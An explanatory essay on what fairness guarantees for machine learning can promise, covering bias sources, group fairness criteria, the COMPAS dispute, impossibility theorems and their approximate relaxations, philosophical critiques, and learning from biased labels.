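# Fairness guarantees for machine learning trained on human-generated data: what can be achieved and what can be promised

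## What a fairness guarantee would have to say

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of written rules. Banks use it to decide who gets a loan, employers to sort job applications, and courts to estimate which defendants the police will arrest again. The examples are mostly records of what people did and what other people decided about them, and those records differ between men and women, between racial groups, and between young and old. The field of fairness in machine learning studies whether these systems treat such groups acceptably, and how to check. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) traces the field's questions to the 1960s, when psychometricians began to study whether educational tests were fair.

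A fairness guarantee is a promise about how a machine learning system trained on human-generated data will treat different groups. The claim "Our system is unbiased" is too vague to be true or false. Making it precise requires some vocabulary, starting with terms for how group differences get into a model.

### How a model learns from records of people

A lender, for example, might have a table of past loans in which each row is a borrower. Most columns hold features, such as income, debts and credit history. One column holds the label, the recorded outcome that the model is meant to predict, which here is whether the borrower repaid. A learning algorithm searches for a rule that turns the features into scores that fit the labels as closely as possible. The lender then uses the rule to score new applicants and approves everyone above a cutoff.

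A learning algorithm learns whatever patterns help it fit the labels. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) gives two examples, that smoking is associated with cancer and that girls like pink. Most people would want a model to learn the first and might not want it to learn the second, which is a stereotype, but that preference is a moral judgment that the data doesn't record.

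A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which people compare treatment, often because the law forbids discrimination by it. Deleting its column from the data usually fails as a remedy because other features, called proxies, carry information about it. *Classification*, a chapter of the same book, imagines a start-up that predicts income from DNA. DNA contains information about ancestry, which correlates with income in the United States, so the model ends up using ancestry although nobody gave it such a column. Deleting the proxies too is often a bad idea, because they can be relevant to the decision. The age at which someone began to program correlates with gender, but it is also useful for assessing an applicant for a programming job.

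### Four ways in for group differences

Some differences in the records reflect real differences in circumstances. If a group has had worse schools and lower wages, its members may default more often, and perfectly accurate loan records will show that. Mitchell and colleagues call this societal bias. They argue that even if someone could measure crime perfectly, with no statistical error, the data would still reflect objectionable social conditions, including past decisions about what counts as a crime. Collecting more of the same data does not remove this bias.

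Label bias is error in the recorded outcomes that differs between groups. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but the records show only whom the police arrested, so a group that the police watch more closely appears to commit more crime. Automated essay grading has the same problem because the labels are scores from human graders, some of whom hold prejudices about the way certain groups write. Ordinary testing misses this error because developers test a model against labels from the same source, so a model that copies the graders' prejudice exactly will get a perfect score.

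Unequal sampling affects who appears in the data. Boston once collected pothole reports through a smartphone app, and more reports came from the wealthier parts of town, where more people owned smartphones. Lenders have a subtler version of this problem. They learn whether someone repays only if they made the loan, so the people they turned away are missing from the training data. Even a representative sample puts small groups at a disadvantage, because the algorithm has fewer examples of them to learn from, and the overall error rate can easily hide the resulting mistakes. If a group makes up 4 percent of the test data, wrong predictions for half of its members add only two percentage points to the overall error rate.

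A fairness guarantee would also have to address the choice of what to predict. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) describes a health care algorithm that used a patient's predicted cost as a measure of how sick the patient was. Cost was the wrong thing to predict, even if the billing records were completely accurate. Of the patients the algorithm picked for extra care, 17.7 percent were Black; correcting for the bias would have raised the share to 46.5 percent.

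The distinction between a bad label and a bad target is not sharp. Arrest data may record arrests perfectly but crimes poorly, and whether that makes the label or the target bad depends on what the developer claims to predict. Still, the developer needs better records to fix a bad label, but has to predict something else to fix a bad target.

### Three meanings of "bias"

*Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) defines bias neutrally, as deviation from a standard. Problems arise when people argue about bias with different standards in mind.

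In statistics, an estimate is biased if on average it misses the true value. A shop whose delivery estimates are always a few hours too early has a bias of this kind, and social groups do not come into it. In much public debate the word means a gap between groups. A 2016 investigation of Amazon's free same-day delivery, which Barocas and colleagues discuss, found that in many US cities the share of White residents whose neighborhood qualified was more than double the share of Black residents. That is a gap, whatever its cause. The word can also mean wrongful discrimination, a gap or a treatment that does harm and lacks a justification. Amazon replied that it had chosen the neighborhoods by cost and efficiency. Whether that is good enough depends on the history of racial segregation in those cities, and more measurement of delivery zones will not decide it. (Had the system favored ZIP codes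 ending in an odd digit, as Barocas and colleagues remark, nobody would have raised a similar outcry.)

A system can be biased in one sense and unbiased in another. Danks and London describe a case for adding one bias to remove another. To avoid prolonging existing injustice, a developer of an algorithm for allocating health care might deliberately train it on data that depict a fairer population than the real one, which makes the model statistically biased.

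"Eliminate bias" can therefore mean three things. If bias means statistical error, the predictions must be right on average, and an accurate model of an unequal society can meet that standard while reproducing every gap between groups. If bias means those gaps, some rate must be the same in every group, and the claim has no definite meaning until someone specifies the rate. If bias means wrongful discrimination, any remaining differences must be justified, and people can dispute that even when they agree on all the figures. One seller of face recognition software claimed "zero" bias, and a buyer could not tell from the phrase alone which meaning the seller intended.

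### Counting errors

The rates are calculated from the confusion matrix, a table that counts cases by the model's decision and the true outcome. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan and repayment is the positive outcome.

| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 400 true positives | 100 false positives | 500 |
| Refused | 100 false negatives | 400 true negatives | 500 |
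| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The selection rate is the share of all applicants whom the lender approves (500 of 1,000, or 50 percent). The false positive rate is the share approved among those who would default (100 of 500, or 20 percent). The false negative rate is the share refused among those who would repay (100 of 500, or 20 percent). Precision is the share of approved applicants who repay (400 of 500, or 80 percent). The base rate is the share of all applicants for whom the predicted outcome, repayment, is true (500 of 1,000, or 50 percent).

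The round numbers make the denominators look less important than they are. A refused applicant who would have repaid cares about the false negative rate. The lender cares about precision, because it knows the score but not the outcome when it decides. A real lender can't fill in the middle row, since nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. It can compute its selection rate and precision from its own records, but it has to estimate both error rates.

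### The fairness criteria

Now add a second group of 1,000 applicants, of whom only 300 would repay.

Equal selection rates (also called demographic parity) means that the lender approves the same share of each group, which here is 500 people in each. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raises two objections. A lender could choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other and still pass. And where base rates differ, even a model that predicted every repayment correctly would fail, since it would approve 500 people in one group and 300 in the other. Mitchell and colleagues give two arguments in favor. Approval rates can be observed even when true outcomes cannot, and someone who believes that the recorded difference in outcomes is itself an error or an injustice has little reason to accept it as a justification for different decisions.

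The impact ratio expresses the same comparison as a fraction, dividing one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. US employment guidelines treat a ratio below 80 percent as possible grounds for a lawsuit, a threshold known as the "80 percent rule". Barocas and colleagues stress that a shortfall alone is not illegal; a court must also find it unjustified or avoidable.

Equal error rates, which Hardt and colleagues introduced as "equalized odds", require false positive and false negative rates to be the same in each group. If the lender keeps both at 20 percent in the second group, it approves 240 of the 300 who would repay and 140 of the 700 who would default. That is 380 approvals, a selection rate of 38 percent and an impact ratio of 0.76, so the lender meets this criterion exactly but falls below the 80 percent line. Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker version,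 equal opportunity, which requires only that people with the good outcome, here those who would repay, have the same chance of a loan in either group. A perfect predictor satisfies both versions, but "perfect" here means that it agrees with the labels, so any faults in the labels affect both. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) reports, from analysis and numerical tests, that fairness criteria differ considerably in how well they withstand faulty data, and that naively imposing one on such data can increase unfairness.

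*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) defines calibration within groups as a match between scores and actual outcomes in each group. For example, about 70 percent of the people in each group who score 0.7 should turn out positive. A loan officer can then read a 0.7 the same way whatever the applicant's group. This guarantee is often easy to meet. *Classification* describes an ordinary model that predicted income from US census data for three states. With no fairness adjustment, its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. However, *Inherent Trade-Offs* also proves that calibration conflicts with balanced errors except in special cases.

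All of these compare group averages. Individual fairness compares people: similar people should get similar treatment. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, made this exact. Let d(x, y) be a distance between two applicants x and y, from 0 to 1, that measures how different they are for the task at hand, and let M(x) and M(y) be the probabilities with which the lender gives each of them each decision. The rule is

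D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 60 percent chance of approval, the other's chance must lie between 50 and 70 percent. The mathematics is easy and the distance is not. Somebody has to say how far apart a nurse with two late payments and a builder with none really are, and Dwork and colleagues, who imagine a regulator or a civil rights organization proposing the measure, count its availability among the most challenging parts of their framework.

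*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes the choice of a fairness criterion as a normative judgment about which inequalities are acceptable in a given setting. Calculation cannot determine which criterion is right.

### The parts of a testable promise

An outcome guarantee is a promise about a system's results. No one can test it unless it specifies a metric, the groups to compare, a tolerance, a confidence level, and the population and period it covers.

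If the metric involves errors, the promise must also specify which recorded outcome counts as the truth. An outsider can check group criteria of this sort using only the decisions, outcomes and group memberships, without seeing the model. But Hardt and colleagues show that such a check cannot distinguish between different causes of the same figures, some of which may seem fair and others not.

A fairness guarantee has to name the groups it covers carefully. Mitchell and colleagues cite a test of commercial software that guesses gender from photographs, which found that the software was least accurate for darker-skinned women. A seller could promise small gaps in accuracy between men and women, and between people with lighter and darker skin, and keep both promises while the software still performed badly for darker-skinned women.

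The tolerance is the largest gap that still counts as compliance, and it can be a difference or a ratio. For rare decisions, a gap that is small as a difference can be large as a ratio. Approval rates of 2 percent and 1 percent, for example, differ by only one percentage point, but the impact ratio is 0.5.

A fairness guarantee needs a confidence level because tests use samples. With 1,000 sampled applicants in each group and approval rates near 50 percent, a measured gap of zero is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true gap of up to about 4.4 points in either direction. If one group has only 100 sampled applicants, the margin grows to about 10 points. The test then cannot confirm that the gap is within a five-point tolerance, even if the true gap is zero.

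A fairness guarantee has to state the population and period it covers. Danks and London imagine a self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh, which may show no bias relative to Pittsburgh but is biased relative to the whole United States. The people a model is used on also change over time, and one group may change faster than another. A guarantee that holds for its stated population can still leave out how people came to be in it. For example, a risk score might treat everyone under arrest evenly although the police arrested some of them for poor reasons.

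A complete outcome guarantee might read: "For applications to this loan in Ohio between January and June 2027, a random sample will show with 95 percent confidence that the approval rates of women and men differ by less than five percentage points."

A process commitment is a promise about what the developer will do. For the same loan it might read: "Every three months we will measure approval rates for women and men, publish them within thirty days, and investigate any gap above five percentage points."

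The developer can break the outcome guarantee without doing anything wrong, because outcomes depend on who applies and how the economy treats them. The developer controls whether it keeps the process commitment, but that commitment promises applicants much less. If women's approval rate fell to half of men's, the developer would keep its word by publishing the figure and looking into it.

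## Proofs that fairness criteria conflict with one another

The sample promise about the Ohio loan covered only the approval rate. A careful buyer might also want scores that are calibrated within groups and error rates that are equal across groups. When base rates differ between groups, no developer can supply both unless the model predicts perfectly. Psychometricians studying test fairness had proved similar results by the 1970s. Computer scientists and statisticians returned to the problem after 2016 because of an argument about a tool that American courts use.

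### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. Its questionnaire covers prior arrests, employment, housing and criminal behavior among friends and family, but not race. Courts across the United States have used the scores in decisions about pretrial release, sentencing and parole.

In May 2016 ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, compared the COMPAS risk scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9 percent of Black defendants and 23.5 percent of white defendants as higher risk. Among people who did reoffend, it had rated 28 percent of Black defendants and 47.7 percent of white defendants as lower risk. Overall accuracy was similar, at 63 percent for Black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants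 (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*).

Northpointe, the developer, now called equivant, replied that ProPublica had picked the wrong measure. Its *Response to ProPublica* rejects the finding of racial bias and defends the scores by citing predictive parity, or equal precision, meaning that a high-risk rating was about as likely to be right for a Black defendant as for a white one. Academic critics added that the scores were well calibrated for both groups.

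Neither side's main figures were badly wrong. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a processing error that had raised the recidivism rate in ProPublica's dataset from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The error also distorted precision, but it had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, on which ProPublica based its charge.

### Why calibration and balanced errors conflict

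Kleinberg and colleagues asked whether any risk score could satisfy both sides. They set three conditions: the score must be calibrated within groups, the average score of people who turn out positive must be the same in each group, and so must the average score of people who turn out negative. The last two conditions extend equal error rates from yes-or-no decisions to scores.

A short calculation shows the conflict. Let p be a group's base rate, s₁ the average score of its positives and s₀ the average score of its negatives. In a calibrated group the average score equals the base rate, so

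p·s₁ + (1 − p)·s₀ = p, and therefore (1 − p)·s₀ = p·(1 − s₁).

If s₁ is less than 1, this gives s₀/(1 − s₁) = p/(1 − p). Balance makes the left side the same in both groups, so the base rates must be the same too. If s₁ = 1, then s₀ = 0, so every positive gets a score of 1 and every negative gets a score of 0, which means the score predicts perfectly.

The criteria can therefore be met together only when base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The first case is less useful than it sounds, because Kleinberg and colleagues show that it works with a score that gives everybody the same number. Their theorem also holds however the scores are produced, so a judge who estimates risks by hand faces the same conflict.

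*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) proved a similar result for yes-or-no ratings. The proof uses an identity that takes three steps to derive. In a group of N people with base rate p, PPV is the precision, FPR is the false positive rate and FNR is the false negative rate.

1. There are pN positives, and the tool catches a share 1 − FNR of them, so the true positives number pN(1 − FNR).
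2. A precision of PPV means (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive.
3. The false positive rate divides the false positives by the (1 − p)N people who are negative. N cancels, which leaves

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. For example, if a court's tool has a precision of 80 percent and a false negative rate of 20 percent in both groups, its false positive rate will be higher in the group with the higher base rate.

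| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Would reoffend, flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Would not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Would not reoffend, flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A person who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be on the high-risk list in group A as in group B. The court could remove that gap only by giving up something else. If it flagged 120 more people in group B who would not reoffend, both groups would have a false positive rate of 20 percent, but precision in group B would fall to 50 percent. If it instead cut group A's false positive rate to 5 percent and kept precision at 80 percent, it would flag only 100 of the 500 people in group A who would reoffend.

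Here too, the criteria can be met together if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. With yes-or-no ratings, a tool that misses some reoffenders can also meet them if it never flags anyone wrongly, because its false positive rate is then zero in both groups.

In Chouldechova's Broward County data, 51 percent of Black and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. (The data came from ProPublica, so both rates are probably too high.) With those base rates, a tool with equal precision and equal false negative rates for both groups would have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. ProPublica found a ratio of 1.9, mostly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones. Mathematical necessity is therefore only a partial defense of COMPAS, because a tool with equal precision had to have unequal error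 rates of some kind, but not the ones COMPAS had.

Chouldechova also calculated how the gap in false positive rates affects penalties. If a high-risk rating adds a fixed amount to a penalty, the average penalty for harmless people differs between the groups by that amount times the gap. In the example above, if the rating added 12 months, penalties for harmless people would average 1.8 months longer in group A than in group B.

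### The Pokémon theorem

These proofs show that particular combinations of criteria cannot hold together. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves a limit that applies to any finite list of criteria, even when every criterion on the list holds. If the groups' data differ at all, some criterion that is not on the list fails.

The proof expresses fairness criteria geometrically. Many of these criteria compare an average between groups. Equal selection rates, for example, means that if each person is assigned a 1 when the model selects them and a 0 when it does not, the average is the same in both groups. Other criteria compare averages of other functions of a person's data.

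Each group can be represented as a point in a space whose coordinates are averages of this kind. The space is defined by a kernel, a formula for how similar two people's records are. With a suitable kernel, two groups share a point only if their data have the same distribution. The difference vector δ runs from one group's point to the other's. Each criterion is a direction v in the same space, and the gap between the groups on that criterion is the dot product ⟨v, δ⟩. The criterion holds when this product is zero, meaning v and δ are at right angles.

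Suppose a model passes m criteria but the groups' data still differ. Then δ is not zero, and it is at right angles to all m directions. The model will therefore fail a new criterion that points along δ, by the full length of δ. If the developer satisfies that criterion too and the data still differ, the same argument applies to the m + 1 criteria.

For example, if everyone in one group earns $40,000, while half of the other group earns $20,000 and half earns $60,000, the groups have the same average income but different average squared incomes. Two other groups could match on both of those averages and still differ on the average cubed income.

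Matsui Smola and Smola also show that for every finite list of m fairness criteria, there are groups that satisfy all of them and still differ. The criteria, plus the rule that the shares of a population add up to 100 percent, make m + 1 equations. If you sort people into m + 2 bins, there are more unknowns than equations, so the sizes of the bins can change without affecting any criterion. This requires data with infinitely many possible values. If the data can take only d values, d − 1 well-chosen criteria are enough to show that the groups are identical. The argument doesn't depend on base rates, so it also applies when they are equal.

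Fair representation learning tries to remove group differences from the data. It replaces a person's original features with new ones that carry no group information but still help predict the outcome, so that any model that uses them will be fair. Matsui Smola and Smola take this to require that the new features have the same distribution in both groups, both overall and among people with the same outcome. They prove that when base rates differ between the groups, features that meet both requirements carry no information about the outcome.

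A feature with two values, high and low, shows why. Suppose that in both groups, a share t of positives and a share f of negatives have the high value. In a group with base rate p, the overall share with the high value is then pt + (1 − p)f, or f + p(t − f). With base rates of 50 and 20 percent, the two groups' shares differ by 0.3 × (t − f). They are equal only if t = f, which means the high value is as common among negatives as among positives and the feature predicts nothing. The full proof extends this argument to whole distributions, but it needs both requirements. If a developer requires only equality among people with the same outcome, features can still be very informative, and can even predict the outcome perfectly.

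Approximate fairness is possible, and the paper gives its price. For yes-or-no decisions, let ε be the gap in selection rates and ρ the larger of the gaps in false positive and true positive rates (the true positive rate is 1 − FNR). Let the signal be the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, ignoring the sign. Then, in each group,

ε + ρ ≥ (difference in base rates) × (signal).

A rule with a true positive rate of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 20 percent has a signal of 0.6. If the base rates are 50 and 20 percent, the rule's gaps must add up to at least 0.18. In the version of the COMPAS data that Matsui Smola and Smola used, the base rates differ by only 13.2 points, so the minimum for the same signal is about 0.08.

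This bound can be reached, up to a point. A developer can take a rule with equal error rates and, for a random share of people, replace its decision with a fixed answer. The signal and the gap in selection rates then shrink by the same proportion. To get more signal than the best rule with equal error rates offers, the developer has to let the error rates differ. In tests on COMPAS and two sets of income data, rules that drew a random cutoff for each group came close to the bound, while most existing methods for learning fair features fell well short of it. In all 30 combinations of dataset and random split, equal error rates reduced the signal only for the group whose outcomes were easier to predict.

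### Is every statistical difference unfair?

Matsui Smola and Smola count a criterion as violated whenever some average differs between the groups. By that standard, the difference in average height between men and women is a violation, but it causes no injustice when a lender's model ignores height. They acknowledge in the appendix that whether a difference matters for a decision depends on the application. No finite list of criteria can certify that two groups have identical data, but identical data is much more than most people mean by fairness.

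When both the decision and the outcome are yes-or-no, a group's results fill the four cells of a confusion matrix, and the base rate and the two error rates determine the share in each cell. If two groups match on all three rates, they also match on every measure that compares decisions with recorded outcomes. Any remaining difference must involve something else about the people, such as their age or neighborhood. That difference can be serious, as with the face software that was least accurate for darker-skinned women, or trivial, and the confusion matrix doesn't show which.

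The unchecked remainder is sometimes small. On COMPAS, the best two criteria left only 10 percent of the squared difference between the groups. Matching that took 12 and 30 criteria on the income datasets. However, these criteria are abstract directions that a computer finds in the data, and no regulator would recognize them as tests of fairness.

The theorem rules out inferring "our model is fair" from "our model passed every test on this list", as sellers would like to do. It does not rule out a promise to meet one named criterion.

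### Nearly satisfying the criteria together

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, object that practitioners seldom need exact equality. They allowed precision, false positive rates and false negative rates to differ between groups by up to five percentage points. From five real datasets, including Ukrainian school examinations, Taiwanese loans and US census data, they formed 32 pairs of a prediction task and an attribute such as sex or race. For each pair, they used an optimization program to search for a set of people to select that kept all three gaps within the tolerance without reducing precision. The program found such a set for 29 of the 32 pairs, for at least some selection sizes.

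The selection sizes that worked varied widely. For commuting time and race, where base rates differed by up to 20.6 points, selecting 5 to 55 percent of people worked. For diabetes risk and sex, where they differed by 45 points, only selecting 5 to 10 percent did. For the German examination, where base rates for rural and urban pupils differed by 18.4 points and the overall rate was low, no size worked. Splitting people by both race and sex cannot narrow the largest difference in base rates and may widen it, so a promise becomes harder to keep as it covers more groups.

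None of this contradicts the theorems. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which a score can nearly meet their three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. But a tolerance of five points can still allow base rates to differ by 10 or even 20 points.

The figure of 29 out of 32 comes from a program that knew everyone's outcome when it chose whom to select, which a real model would not know. The experiment shows only that suitable selections exist, and Bell and colleagues leave open how to train a model that finds them.

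The other reason is that the false positive rates are compared by their difference rather than their ratio. If the court flags so few people that it misses 80 percent of reoffenders in each group, with precision still at 80 percent, the false positive rates are 5 percent in group A and 1.25 percent in group B. The tool passes because the rates are within five points, yet someone in group A who would not reoffend is still four times as likely to be flagged. When precision and false negative rates are equal across groups, that ratio depends only on the base rates, so flagging fewer people does not change it. Bell and colleagues found that small selections make the criteria easier to satisfy, which they attribute to the higher precision of short lists. Part of the reason is probably that every false positive rate becomes small.

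Even so, a developer facing moderate differences in base rates should check what is feasible before telling a customer that the criteria are incompatible.

### Whether the criteria are requirements of fairness

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) argues that some of the conflicting criteria are not requirements of fairness, in which case the theorems create no moral dilemma. The paper describes a procedure that is obviously fair and checks which criteria it violates.

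Each person is randomly given a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, then randomly assigned to room A or room B. An algorithm predicts whose coin will land heads. It uses the labeled chance as the risk score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It does not use the room, and no other method could predict better.

In room A, 12 people have coins with a 0.75 chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 0.125 chance. In room B, 10 people have 0.6 coins and 10 have 0.4 coins. If the coins land heads at exactly their labeled rates, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. Yet the false positive rate is 30 percent in room A and 40 percent in room B. The false negative rates are 10 and 40 percent, and precision is 75 and 60 percent. Hedden lists eleven statistical criteria from the literature, and this algorithm violates all of them except calibration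 within groups. It does so because room B's coins are closer to even, which makes its people harder to predict.

The argument refutes the claim that a criterion is always necessary, since one counterexample is enough. It is weaker against the claim that equal error rates matter in court. Hedden acknowledges that rooms, unlike races, have no history of oppression and do not influence what coins people hold. He also acknowledges that a violation may still be evidence of unfairness. *People are not coins* (2022) replies that morally different kinds of prediction call for different fairness constraints. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) reaches a similar view about calibration, arguing that violating it is unfair in some cases but not in others, so arguments from single examples do not generalize.

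*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) argues against a common defense of calibration, that it makes a score "mean the same thing" in every group. Its subtitle refers to the reference class problem, which is that each person belongs to many groups at once. Among people who score 0.7, the predicted outcome might occur for 70 percent of men and 70 percent of women, but for 90 percent of the young and 50 percent of the old.

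Calibration is also easy to satisfy in objectionable ways. A tool that gave everyone in group A a score of 0.5 and everyone in group B a score of 0.2 would be perfectly calibrated within both groups, even though it judged people only by their group. Hedden does not claim that calibration is sufficient for fairness, and discusses a similar case in which the coins have no labels, but all of room A's coins have a 0.1 chance of heads and all of room B's have a 0.3 chance. In that case, only a prediction based on the room is calibrated. Hedden would rather give up the rule against using group membership than give up calibration, but many readers will think the opposite choice is right.

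The philosophical question of whether fairness requires equal error rates matters less for someone writing a guarantee. A customer can demand equal error rates whatever the answer, and the developer still cannot promise them together with calibration.

### Looking beyond the decision

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2021) accepts the mathematics but objects to the framing. The theorems assume that the groups have different base rates and that a bad score has bad consequences. Green argues that neither condition is inevitable in pretrial decisions. On this account, Black defendants have a higher measured risk because of past and present discrimination, and a high-risk rating is harmful because courts respond to it with jail.

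This also casts doubt on perfect prediction as a way to avoid the conflict between fairness criteria. In the worked example, with a perfect tool, half of group A and a fifth of group B would go to jail. Green argues that this would punish people for conditions their group did not choose.

Green instead proposes reforms before and after the decision. Governments can first narrow the difference in base rates through education, housing and welfare, and by repealing laws that criminalized minority groups' behavior. Courts can then make a high score less harmful by detaining fewer people or by offering support to high-risk defendants. Green reports that several jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for misdemeanors and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in recidivism. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) similarly argues that an algorithm's statistical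 properties have at best an unclear connection to what happens to people.

The worked example supports the second half of the proposal. Suppose a high-risk rating leads to help with housing instead of jail. The tool still misses 20 percent of the people in each group who need help, so the harmful error is now equal across groups. The false positive rates are still 20 and 5 percent, but a false positive now means that someone received help they did not need. Hardly anyone would consider this result scandalous, even though the numbers and the theorem are unchanged.

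"Escape" overstates the first half, because closing the difference in base rates is one of the two exceptions Kleinberg and colleagues had already identified, and it may take decades. A court that has to decide this week whom to detain can't change the base rates or the law, so it still has to choose which criterion to give up.

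## Proofs about learning from biased or limited data

Calibration and equal error rates conflict because base rates differ between groups. But developers can't observe base rates directly, only the share of people in each group who have a positive label, and label bias can raise or lower that share.

### Two worlds with the same records

Suppose an employer trains a model on past decisions by human reviewers to predict which applicants are qualified. The reviewers approved 500 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 400 of 1,000 in group B. They judged group A correctly. In world 1, half of group B is qualified too, but the reviewers wrongly rejected a fifth of those people. In world 2, only 40 percent of group B is qualified, and the reviewers made no mistakes.

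| Group B | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 500 | 400 |
| Qualified but rejected | 100 | 0 |
| Approved in the records | 400 | 400 |
| Rejected in the records | 600 | 600 |

The applicants' features may not help distinguish the two worlds. Suppose the wrongful rejections in world 1 fall at random on qualified people in group B. If 75 percent of group B's applicants with a certain degree are qualified, the reviewers might approve only 60 percent of all group B applicants with that degree. In world 2, 60 percent of those applicants may actually be qualified. The same can be true for every combination of features, so the two worlds can produce identical data. Collecting more records only makes the employer more certain that the approval rate is 40 percent.

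A model that copies the reviewers exactly makes no mistakes in world 2, but in world 1 it rejects 100 qualified people. A model that selects 500 people from each group could make no mistakes in world 1, but in world 2 it has to accept at least 100 unqualified people from group B. Testing on held-out records cannot show which world is the real one, because the same reviewers labeled those records too.

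### What the records can rule out

Records can sometimes show that a specific account of the bias is false. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on a person's group and true label. In world 1, reviewers reject a fifth of group B's qualified applicants, so under this assumption they approve at most 80 percent of any type of applicant in group B. If the records show that they approved all of group B's applicants with doctorates, world 1 is false.

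Favier and colleagues analyze a made-up dataset in which 71 percent of men and 27 percent of women have the favorable label. Every man with a doctorate has it and no man with only a bachelor's degree does. This rules out random labeling mistakes among the men, so their true rate must be 71 percent. The women's true rate could be at most 41 percent. Random labeling mistakes therefore cannot have produced these data from two groups with equal base rates. But they could have produced the data if men and women with the same degree were equally likely to be qualified and reviewers wrongly rejected a third of the qualified women.

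Such refutations are only as reliable as their assumption about how mistakes happen. Reviewers who approved every applicant with a doctorate but wrongly rejected more of the other applicants could have produced the same records.

Favier and colleagues prove that if the chance of appearing in the data depends on group and true outcome, equal base rates can explain any recorded gap, so the records alone cannot rule them out. For example, suppose group B began with 600 qualified and 600 unqualified people, but 200 of the qualified people never applied. If the reviewers judged every applicant correctly, the records would again contain 400 approvals and 600 rejections.

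This third world needs a different remedy from world 1. The labels are correct, so a perfect model would select 40 percent of the people in group B's records. Forcing the model to select 50 percent would make it worse. Favier and colleagues use this effect to explain an earlier simulation, in which methods that equalized selection rates worked when the labels were biased but overcorrected when people were missing from the data.

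### Assuming accurate data or equal groups

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish two often unstated assumptions about such data. They separate the construct space, which contains the qualities a decision-maker cares about, from the observed space, which contains the available measurements. For example, a college might care about perseverance but have only survey results about it.

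The first assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the distance between any two people in the observed space differs from their distance in the construct space by at most some small number ε. Two people within ε of each other in reality are then within 2ε of each other in the data, so a developer who treats similar records similarly also treats similar people similarly. Friedler and colleagues show that without this assumption, nobody can guarantee fairness, which they define as a form of individual fairness applied to the construct space.

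The second assumption, "we're all equal", is that the groups have similar abilities in the construct space, so a gap in the data comes from how the data arose. (Favier and colleagues use the same name for a different assumption, that people with the same features are equally likely to be qualified whatever their group.) An employer who believes the first assumption concludes that world 2 is real. One who believes the second rejects world 2 but still has to choose between world 1 and the world with missing applicants.

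Neither assumption is right everywhere. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys in which white Americans were at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans were more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offenses. Assuming equal groups seems reasonable for drug offenses. For violent crime, the paper reports limited evidence that differences in policing are not a major factor in arrests, so the arrest records may be closer to the truth.

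### Recovering from biased labels

Under the right assumption, a fairness constraint can make a model more accurate. Blum and Stangl (2019) prove this in *Recovering from Biased Data* for a setting much like world 1. The data are correct for group A but biased for group B. In each group, the best possible rule approves the same share of people and errs at random on a share η of them, so the base rates are equal.

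Suppose η is 25 percent and the reviewers wrongly reject 40 percent of the qualified people in group B. Of every 100 applicants in group B whom the best rule would approve, 75 are qualified, and the reviewers reject 30 of those. The records therefore contain 45 approvals and 55 rejections for these 100 applicants. An algorithm that minimizes errors on these records will reject everyone in group B.

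Equal opportunity requires the model to accept the same share of positively labeled people in each group. The best rule still meets this requirement on the biased records, because the reviewers are equally likely to misjudge promising and unpromising qualified people. But a model that rejects all of group B must now reject all of group A too. For every 100 promising applicants in each group, that adds 50 recorded errors in group A and removes only 10 in group B. Unless group B is much larger than group A, the algorithm makes fewer recorded errors by accepting promising applicants from both.

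More generally, let s be group B's share of the population and ν the share of its qualified people who get a wrong label. If no records are missing, the algorithm recovers the best rule when

(1 − s)(1 − 2η) + s[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0.

The first term is recorded approvals minus recorded rejections among promising applicants in group A, and the second is the same difference for group B. In the example, with s at 30 percent, the sum is 0.35 − 0.03 = 0.32. If records are also missing, the formula includes the rates at which people drop out, and a second condition ensures that the algorithm does not accept everyone. If group B is at most a third of the population and η is below a quarter, both conditions hold for any bias short of total.

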